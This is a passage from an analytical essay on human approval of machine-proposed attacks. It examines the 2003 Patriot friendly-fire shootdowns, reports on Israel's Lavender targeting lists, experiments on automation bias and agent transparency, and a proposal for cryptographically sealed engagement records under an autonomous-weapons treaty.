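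Even so, the board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

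### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered launchers put on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Eleven days after the shootdown, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew back towards his carrier over central Iraq.

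The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives one of two accounts of how it happened, based on Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

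In Hawley's account, nobody ordered a launch. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

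The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The false track would explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, and Central Command's summary does not explain this. But Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in an account that supports his warning. If Central Command is right, people approved a wrong proposal, but if Hawley is right, the launchers' standby setting was the only firing permit left, and an officer gave it without knowing. Arkin's reversible override has a similar weakness, because the effect of a person's input depends on a setting she may have forgotten. A permit to fire should therefore be a separate action with no other meaning.

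The matching reports also show how a shared information system can spread an error. Two batteries appeared to the command centre to confirm each other. If the same interference caused both reports, their agreement was weak evidence, and a display that showed only the agreement would have made the error more convincing. Operators need to see which sensors support a track and whether those sensors could share a fault.

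Central Command took no disciplinary action over White's death, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Lavender's lists of names

Lavender lists targets, and people plan and carry out the strikes. Although it is not a robot, it is relevant here because an officer who approves a name on the list is giving something close to a firing permit.

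The main public account of Lavender is an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. He spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. Another system, the Gospel, marks buildings for attack, while Lavender marks people. Its formal purpose, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, is to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes.

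Early in the war, the army reportedly gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without checking why the software had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence behind it. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an excerpt from the report, quotes one officer who typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to make sure that it was a man. He described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

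If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. The check the officer described would have caught few of these errors, because a man the software had wrongly marked would pass it. At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. These are calculations of what such a procedure could let through, not a count of people killed. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own practice.

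Approving a name also did not set the time or place of the attack. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another system from the +972 report, "Where's Daddy?", which monitored the people Lavender had identified and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. Whoever approved the name could not have known who would be in the house that night, so judging proportionality would have required a new decision when the alert arrived.

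The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that they direct strikes only at military targets and follow the rules of proportionality and precaution. In the statement, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They said that analysts must examine each target independently and that information systems are merely tools for them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) quotes the same reply, in which the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) reported that days later a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender's use in collecting and analysing information on alleged Hamas targets.

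Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to gather information about suspected members of armed groups. They disagree about whether the software judges who is a member and whether officers check its output. Later work has narrowed this disagreement only slightly. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding concerns the quality of the lists, not how long anyone spent checking them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that the military's AI tools have improved speed more than accuracy. It also cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims, including those of +972, unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. A log of which officer approved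 each name, when he did so and what evidence he opened would resolve much of the disagreement.

### Comparing the permits

| Part of the permit | Korean sentry guns | Patriot in 2003 | Lavender, as officers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Remote operator | Battery crew for the Tornado; command centre for the F/A-18, perhaps unknowingly | Intelligence officer |
| What it covers | The person or group on screen | One radar track | One named person |
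| What the approver sees | Camera images, with a chance to speak to the person | An icon and the IFF result | A name, with no duty to open the evidence |
| Time available | Often many minutes | Ten seconds to a minute | About 20 seconds, by choice |
| How it becomes outdated | The person surrenders or turns back | The track changes course | The person is no longer alone, or was never a fighter |
| If nobody answers | Disputed | Holds fire in semi-automatic mode, fires in automatic mode | No strike |

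The time available for these decisions is a poor guide to their quality. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, regard a fighter pilot as having meaningful control even with only seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They say such control requires a conscious and informed decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon used by properly trained people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a conscious decision but lacked the information and the training. Lavender's reported users faced no incoming missile and could have spent an hour on each name. Their permit was weak because the army did not require them to look at the evidence.

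When a weapon can fire without a human permit, the remedy is a lock that only a deliberate human act can open. A bad permit needs a different remedy. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot down the F/A-18, and a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would have waited for an operator's permit. A sentry gun left in an automatic mode would pose the same danger.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado gave the firing permit. Lavender's reported users also approved attacks, as did the command centre, if Central Command is right. A rule requiring human approval for each attack would therefore have changed nothing. The people involved needed evidence from outside the machine that proposed the attack, and orders that allowed them to doubt it. These cases cannot show how much of the error came from deference to the machine rather than from haste or orders, so the laboratory evidence on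 such deference matters.

The Defense Science Board's figures show how a weapon that seldom errs can still give its operators many wrong proposals. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system possibly millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Its two fatal mistakes were a tiny share of those chances, but there were only nine engagements of real missiles in the same war, so the mistakes made up 18% of the times American crews fired. An operator sees only the cases the computer has labelled as threats, and when real threats are rare, many of those labels can be false even if the software is very accurate. A swarm searching a city for a handful of fighters would have the same problem, with far more sensors producing false proposals.

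### Could better training and data links have prevented this?

A defender of Patriot can reply that these were ordinary faults, which ground crews can fix by repairing an IFF set, loading the missing codes and shipping the radios earlier. The Royal Air Force planned to fit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with new IFF equipment by mid-2007. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that a 2003 Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid isolated fire units. The Army later added oversight to its chain of engagement decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Nothing in the British inquiry suggests that the Tornado's loss was unavoidable, and a working IFF reply would have prevented it.

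The Army's record makes the reply less convincing, because friendly-fire shootings persisted even though the Army had every reason to prevent them. Exercises had already shown that IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. In 2006 the Army tested new software and a new command post meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, whose colleagues evaluated the test, reports that friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". A decade later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

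Moving the permit to someone better informed can delay firing for too long. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Its controllers could see more of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can request approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the arrangement was not tested against one.

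Better procedures also depend on records good enough to show what went wrong. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused the shootings. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witnesses from both countries. It still took 12 months, according to the *Twenty-First Report* of the UK Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts, partly because British investigators had trouble getting American technical data in a format their systems could use. Armies that fight together would need to agree before a war on a common format for engagement records and on how to secure them.

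Training and data links would have done much less to prevent the conduct that Lavender's users described, because a faster network would only have brought officers more names. By the users' account, the army knew the approximate error rate and still told officers that they did not need to check the evidence.

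## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

Laboratory researchers can measure deference to a machine directly because they know the right answer in each trial and control what the machine recommends. They look for both automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject correct advice.

Either mistake can kill. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computer had correctly identified it as civilian but the crew rejected that identification, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

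### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with a simulated armed drone. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed, she answered and rated her confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times.

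The robot could not process the photographs and was programmed to disagree with participants in half of the trials, whether or not they were right. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

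| Measure | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or withdrew against their first answer when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred as often to a projected image as to a life-sized machine with a moving face and arms. Online, people changed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain device disagreed through a text box. An army therefore can't expect a plainer interface to stop officers from deferring to the machine.

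Participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believed that had a reason to change their answer to match the robot's. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, and an officer who assumes that an untested machine is competent makes the same mistake.

Students who deferred to the robot and changed their answers had started less confident (49 on average) than those who held firm (66), and they were no more confident afterwards. When the robot agreed with students, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A lieutenant who already suspects that someone on the road is armed could likewise become more certain when the software labels that person a fighter.

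Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring for the farmer on the road, but these participants formed an opinion before seeing the robot's answer, whereas an officer who receives a request to fire sees the machine's answer first.

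### Aircraft identification in nine countries

A larger experiment compared advice from machines with advice from people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

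After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a "team member". The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether its recommendation was right. In control trials, participants received no recommendation and no second chance to answer. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials that allowed it. This figure includes both good and bad changes, and counts trials in which the recommendation matched the first answer, so it isn't comparable with the 58% and 67% in the robot experiments.

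Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. This suggests that a one-hour briefing on AI could make an army officer trust it more without making her better at judging when to trust it.

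Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers in about 18% of trials with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. But the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing. Many participants therefore had little skill at the task, so the experiment is better evidence about whom people rely on when they can't do a task than about experts who abandon a sound judgement.

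### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Their main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

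The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with right advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the estimated rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets also responded more to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for one described as having finished its testing as for one described as not having finished, while the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

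These are the most encouraging current results for people with military training. Even so, a cadet would follow about one in twelve wrong recommendations despite having the means to check them. Training may have reduced that mistake, but cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

The figures for rejected advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total for the cadets is 516 trials, and random assignment would have given them about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind. If the total includes trials in which the AI agreed, some people counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start.

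Training officers only to distrust machines could increase this kind of mistake. Distrust can also last. In a study funded by the Dutch defence ministry, Kox (2025) found that trust is harder to repair after a robot makes an unwelcome choice than after it makes an error.

### How many wrong attacks get through

A firing permit can stop fewer wrong attacks when the officer defers to the machine. Suppose an officer receives 100 proposals to attack, and 5 of them are wrong. If she reviews every proposal carefully and catches 80% of the wrong ones, she stops 4 and 1 remains. If she instead approves 70% of the proposals without review and reviews the other 30% just as carefully, on average she reviews 1.5 of the wrong ones and stops 1.2, so 3.8 remain.

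In general, if N is the number of proposals, w the share that are wrong, d the share she approves without checking, and c the share of wrong proposals she catches when she does check:

wrong attacks approved = N × w × [1 − (1 − d) × c]

| Case | Wrong attacks approved per 100 proposals |
|---|---|
| She checks everything and catches 80% | 1.0 |
| She defers 70% of the time | 3.8 |
| She defers 70% of the time but catches 95% when she checks | 3.6 |
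| She defers 35% of the time and catches 80% when she checks | 2.4 |
| The machine errs only twice in 100, but she defers 95% of the time | 1.9 |

The calculation assumes that one person reviews each proposal, that every approval leads to an attack, and that she checks equally well no matter how often she defers. The 70% and 80% figures are illustrative. No experiment described here measured how often officers approve real targets without looking.

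The most doubtful assumption is that she defers equally often on right and wrong proposals. Holbrook's participants deferred most when they were unsure, and software is also likely to make mistakes on the blurred or ambiguous images that leave people unsure. If all five wrong proposals were among those she approved without checking, all five would get through. If she deferred only on the obvious cases, the number of wrong proposals that got through could stay close to one.

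The third row of the table shows that training officers to inspect images more skilfully helps an army little if they seldom inspect them. The last row shows a risk of improving the machine, which is that officers may become complacent. The better machine with a complacent officer causes almost twice as many wrong attacks as the worse machine with a careful one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

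Careful review also blocks some lawful attacks. If the officer wrongly refuses 10% of the correct proposals she checks, full review blocks 9.5 lawful attacks in every 100 proposals, while the officer who defers 70% of the time blocks about 3. A commander who counts missed enemies, and hears about dead civilians only months later, will think the deferring officer is doing the better job.

### Showing a robot's plan, reasons and predictions

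Designers have tried to help people check a machine's proposals by showing more of how it reached them. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017), an Australian thesis, describes the aim as having operators rely on the machine only when it is correct, which researchers call calibrated trust.

The best-known scheme comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out the SAT model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model sorts what a machine should show into three levels, adapted from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives her surroundings, understands them, and predicts what will happen next. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a robot that guards a fuel depot.

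| Level | What the machine shows | Possible message to the lieutenant |
|---|---|---|
| SAT 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | Tracking one person at 600 metres; requesting one burst |
| SAT 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it is working within | Long object over shoulder resembles a rifle; person is inside the permitted area |
| SAT 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success, and its uncertainty | Person will reach the trees in two minutes; camera cannot separate a rifle from a tool at this distance |

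With SAT 1 alone, the lieutenant knows what the robot will do but has nothing to check. SAT 2 adds a claim she can compare with the picture. The uncertainty in SAT 3 shows her where the robot is most likely to be wrong, and might prompt her to ask for a second camera angle or wait.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments from three research programmes built on the model. None of the experiments involved permission to fire. Selkowitz and colleagues had people watch for threats in a virtual landscape while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy using RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes.

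In the third programme, college students directed several types of unmanned vehicle. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues gave each student two recommended plans for every mission, ranked first and second. Every student worked with all three amounts of information. Stowers and colleagues later repeated the study with a changed screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. The review also describes an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets with an automated aid.

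| Experiment | Correct decisions | Response time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selkowitz: supply robot | People understood and predicted the robot best with all three levels | No result given | No difference | Highest with all three levels |
| Wright: convoy, first experiment | Better with a reason for the new route | No result given | No rise with a reason | Lower with a reason |
| Mercado: vehicle plans | Best with all three levels | No increase | No increase | Rose |
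| Stowers: vehicle plans again | Best with uncertainty added | Longer | No increase | Rose |
| Helldin: target classification | More correct | Longer | Higher | Rose |

In the two studies of vehicle plans, people made better decisions when they saw more of the information behind a recommendation. Mercado's students accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones most reliably when the display showed all three levels of information, so it reduced both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The West Point cadets had shown an advantage only against automation bias.

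Helldin's task was closest to approving a target, and it was the one in which the extra information increased both response time and effort. That result matters more for a firing permit than the finding that workload did not rise in the convoy task. A few more seconds might do no harm on a quiet road, where a slower answer may even mean that the lieutenant has read the reasons, but they could make the permit useless against an incoming missile.

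The table also shows why an army should not judge a display by asking operators whether they trust it. Wright's participants reported more trust with the displays that led them to worse decisions. In the supply-robot experiment, the choice of display explained only about 10% of the variation in trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. That is a good result if the machine is often uncertain, because a display that accurately shows weak evidence should make an officer hesitate.

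### When one more detail made things worse

Wright's first convoy experiment gives the clearest warning about overload. One group of participants saw only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as "1 hour".

The reason helped people catch bad recommendations, but adding the age of the information brought performance back down to about the level of people who had received no reason. The review suggests that the age was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog was still there, that it had cleared, or that the software was out of date, and the participants had no way to find out which.

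This finding is a problem for firing permits because the age of the data is one of the things an approving officer most needs to know. A civilian bus that carried soldiers an hour ago may now carry schoolchildren, so the designer can't just leave the age out. A better display might make clear what the age means for the officer's decision, either by replacing "1 hour" with "nobody has seen soldiers on this bus since 13:10" or by blocking the request until a sensor has checked the bus again. The convoy experiments did not test either design.

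In Wright's second experiment, participants had information about both the old route and the new one. This time, those who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others, but only when the screen showed reasons. Overall, the reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent participants more than they helped anyone. A plausible explanation is that people can rely on a stated reason instead of checking for themselves. Told that a "long object resembles a rifle", a careful lieutenant might look closely at the object, while a tired one might just approve the target.

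The amount of information therefore matters less than whether the officer can use it to check the proposal. The picture, the reason and the main uncertainty might all help her do that. A match score of 0.87 would help only if she knew how often matches with that score had been wrong.

### One display for a group of robots

A separate three-level display for each robot would quickly become unreadable. With twenty robots, the officer would have to read 60 items (one plan, one reason and one prediction per robot), many of them changing every second.

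RoboLeader was software that sat between an operator and a team of robots, so the operator dealt with one program instead of each robot. Earlier experiments found that it lowered perceived workload and improved performance. But when researchers gave it a high degree of autonomy, people checked it less and showed automation bias.

The vehicle-planning studies were part of a project called IMPACT, which gives the operator templates, called "plays", for a group's task. One play might send a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles to search a road. The operator judges the plan as a whole, including the reasons for it and its likely results, and can see the vehicles on a map. This works well for a search, where the vehicles share one purpose and a bad choice mostly wastes time.

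Attacks are harder to summarise. If a swarm proposes twenty targets with the reason "armed men near the bridge", the reason could be true of nineteen and false of the twentieth, and an average certainty for the group would hide the mistake. A permit display would need to highlight exceptions, such as the target with the weakest evidence, the robot whose camera has lost focus, or the attack closest to a house. Researchers would also need to test whether officers then overlook errors that the software did not flag. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alarm sounded.

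The 2018 review also extends the SAT model so that information passes from the person to the machine. If an operator learns from an intelligence report that one of the constraints behind a plan no longer matters, she could tell the software to ignore it. At the depot, the lieutenant might enter that shepherds cross the road before dawn. Every robot in the area could use the fact at once, and she would not have to correct twenty requests one by one. A false report would spread just as quickly, so the shared information system would have to record who entered each report and let others challenge it. The review proposes a chat box for the vehicle planner as a next step, but gives no results for one.

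### What students and simulators can show about soldiers

Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for tests with military, police and emergency staff. Their first sample was 78.5% female, with an average age of about 21. Nobody in either experiment had trained on the robot or would face an inquiry over a mistake. Participants also had to recall the symbol after it had vanished.

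In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the features with a guide, and they were recorded following wrong advice less often. The samples, tasks and counting methods all differ, so the experiments cannot show that checkable evidence explains the gap. The gap is still a reason to let an approving officer replay the video and see the raw image without the software's label.

The West Point results answer part of the objection about students, but cadets are not yet officers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. They were mostly male and all at an American academy, whereas most of the civilians were female and came from nine countries. Practice scores were 77% for the cadets and 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment covers sex and practice scores, but not nationality or every other factor that leads someone to attend West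 Point.

The civilians also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed and most people still know little about AI. Their argument is reasonable for the task but weaker for attitudes to AI, since three years of using chatbots could have made people more trusting or more suspicious. A new civilian sample, tested at the same time as the cadets, would settle the question.

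Other differences could make real operators more deferential than these participants. The experiments lasted 10 or 12 trials and the advice was often wrong, so participants regularly had reason to disagree. An operator whose machine is right 95 times in 100 may go a whole shift without seeing an error, and may also be exhausted. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality testbed for simulating life-or-death emergencies instead of staging them. It could add pressure and realism, though participants would still know that nobody will die.

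Orders are harder to simulate in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues point out that military procedures can require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would look like automation bias, even though the procedures caused them. Patriot crews were trained to trust their system, and Lavender's users reportedly had permission not to check its lists. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, however. A cadet in an experiment works alone at a computer, without such instructions or a commander waiting for targets.

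The laboratory results show that people with the formal power to refuse a machine's targets can still defer to it, even without orders, stress or a long record of success by the machine. But they don't provide an error rate for an army.

### Sharkey's conditions for deliberate approval

Noel Sharkey attributes automation bias to fast, automatic thinking, in which people suppress doubt, believe what fits their expectations and overlook missing evidence. Deliberate reasoning can correct these errors, but it takes attention and time, and stress or a second task can easily disrupt it. Sharkey wants people to reason deliberately every time they decide whether to approve an attack.

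The robot experiments support part of this account. People became more confident when the robot agreed with them at random, as Sharkey would expect of people who favour whatever confirms their first impression. But the students who gave in to the robot were as unsure after changing their answer as before, so they had not suppressed their doubt. Warning people like them that the machine may be wrong would add little, because they already knew they might be making a mistake. They needed a way to resolve the doubt, or a rule that an officer who is unsure must refuse approval.

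Sharkey sets three conditions for approving a machine's target. The person must be aware of the whole target area, including any changes since the planning stage, must participate actively, with enough time to deliberate, and must have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

The experiments barely test the first condition. The supply-robot study mainly measured whether participants knew what the robot was doing and why. A lieutenant could answer those questions perfectly and still not know that a family was sheltering behind the figure on her screen. In the aircraft and drone tasks, the researchers chose the picture, and participants could not ask for a wider one.

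These experiments test part of the second. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the last photograph, but more time could not bring back the missing symbol. The aircraft survey allowed seven or ten seconds, but it combined the shorter limit with harder images, so its results do not isolate the effect of a few more seconds. In both tasks, people decided only whether the target was an enemy. They did not have to weigh a military advantage against the lives of bystanders, which is the judgement the law requires of a commander and the hardest one to check by machine.

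Holbrook and colleagues suggest measures that could strengthen active participation, such as giving people time to think before the machine gives advice, or showing advice only on request. In an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, measures of this kind reduced excessive trust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed theirs when the robot's answer was different. Making the officer answer first may help only if she has good enough evidence to defend her answer.

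None of the experiments tests the third condition, because each trial ended once the participant chose to fire. Participants never had the chance to divert a missile in flight after a child walked into view, for example. A closer test would have trained officers judge several hundred requests over a full shift, with about 5% of the requests wrong. The officers could open a wider camera view on demand, and the people on screen would sometimes move or surrender after approval. The test could record how often each officer looked at the wider view and how often she was right.

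## Altmann and Gubrud's plan for secure records of every attack

After an attack, the army that fired holds the evidence, and outsiders have little reason to trust what it releases. In 2013 Mark Gubrud of Princeton University and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund University, proposed a way for armies to keep their engagement records secret while still letting inspectors detect any later change to them. They set out the plan in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

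The records would support a treaty requiring a responsible person to select every target and decide on every use of force by a robot. The treaty could exempt defences against shells and missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to react. Even these defences would have to wait as long as safely possible for a human decision.

### Checking attacks instead of software

A drone that attacks under remote control may need only a different software setting to attack by itself. Armies would consider code inspections far too intrusive. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that inspections would also achieve little, because an army could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. But by 2024 around 40 countries owned armed drones, and Altmann did not expect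 them to give these up soon.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore want inspectors to check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. A state could still keep a hidden autonomous mode in its robots and pass every inspection until it used that mode. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal.

### Black boxes and glass boxes

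Each attack would produce two full records, one at the control station and one on the robot. The army would keep both in "black boxes". Each black box would have a "glass box" next to it, so called because anyone could examine its hardware and software. The glass box would store only times and hashes, which are short codes computed from the full records.

| Location | Full record, kept by the army | Glass box, read by inspectors |
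|---|---|---|
| Control station | Video and data shown to the operator; a view of her hands on the controls; commands; identity codes of operator and commander | Hash of the record; time of the command to fire |
| Robot | Data from the robot's own systems; the launch or shot, with its time | Hash of that data; time of the shot; a copy of the control station's hash and time |

The control station's record starts just before the operator selects a target and ends shortly after she gives the command to fire. The identity codes could be stored in physical keys that the operator and her commander must look after at all times. The weapon would not work without these keys. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and its time stamp a "use of force identifier". A new international body, the treaty organisation, would register every armed robot, inspect the glass boxes and keep the identifiers.

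### How a hash seals a record

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns any file, from a single word to an hour of video, into a short code of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit when stored on a computer. Anyone who applies the function to the same file gets the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a video from its code, or to make a different file with the same code.

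A state can therefore deposit the code now and keep the file. If it later hands over the file, an inspector computes the code again and compares it with the deposit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which applies the method to the logs of AI agents, calls this a proof of existence and integrity, meaning that the file existed when someone deposited its code and nobody has changed it since. Each attack has its own code, so opening one record reveals nothing about the others.

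Gubrud and Altmann also want states to be able to reveal only some details of an attack. A single code for the whole file would prevent this, because an inspector needs every bit of the file to compute it. The army could instead split the record into parts, such as the video, the commands and the identity codes, and seal them in two steps:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

S = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

H is the hash function, pᵢ is one part of the record, rᵢ is a random number, and ‖ joins two items end to end. The army deposits S. To reveal only the second part, it gives the inspector p₂, r₂ and the codes of the other parts, and the inspector can compute S from these. The random numbers protect short entries. Without them, an outsider who had the code for an officer's ID number could try every possible number until one produced that code.

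Nuclear arms control provides a more developed precedent. In 2005 a report from the US National Academies suggested that states exchange hashes of their full warhead declarations and reveal the contents gradually. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends this to a "passport" for each warhead. Each new entry incorporates the hash of the previous one, so a state cannot alter or delete an old entry without breaking the chain. The passport combines an American and a Russian hash function and remains secure as long as either one does, so neither country has to trust the other's function. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A similar chain on each control station would reveal if someone had deleted the record of an attack that fell between two others.

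### One record, from the shot to the inspection

Suppose the lieutenant guarding the fuel depot serves under such a treaty. At 02:10:04 on 14 March, her console receives the robot's request to fire on the figure with something long over one shoulder. Her key and her captain's are both in the console. She opens the wider camera view and studies it for 21 seconds. At 02:10:52 she presses "approve", and the gun fires one second later.

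The black box at her console saves everything from 02:09:30 to 02:11:00. The console's glass box computes a hash beginning 7d1e from this record and stores it with the time of her command. The robot's glass box detects the burst, stores the time 02:10:53 and adds a hash of the robot's own data. It then receives and stores the console's hash and time, sent over the radio link.

At the end of the month, the army copies the contents of its glass boxes to a national server, and the treaty organisation downloads them through a secure channel. This gives the organisation a list of codes and times, but no pictures. Under the original plan, inspectors would collect the codes on site. In 2024, Altmann added the option of downloading them.

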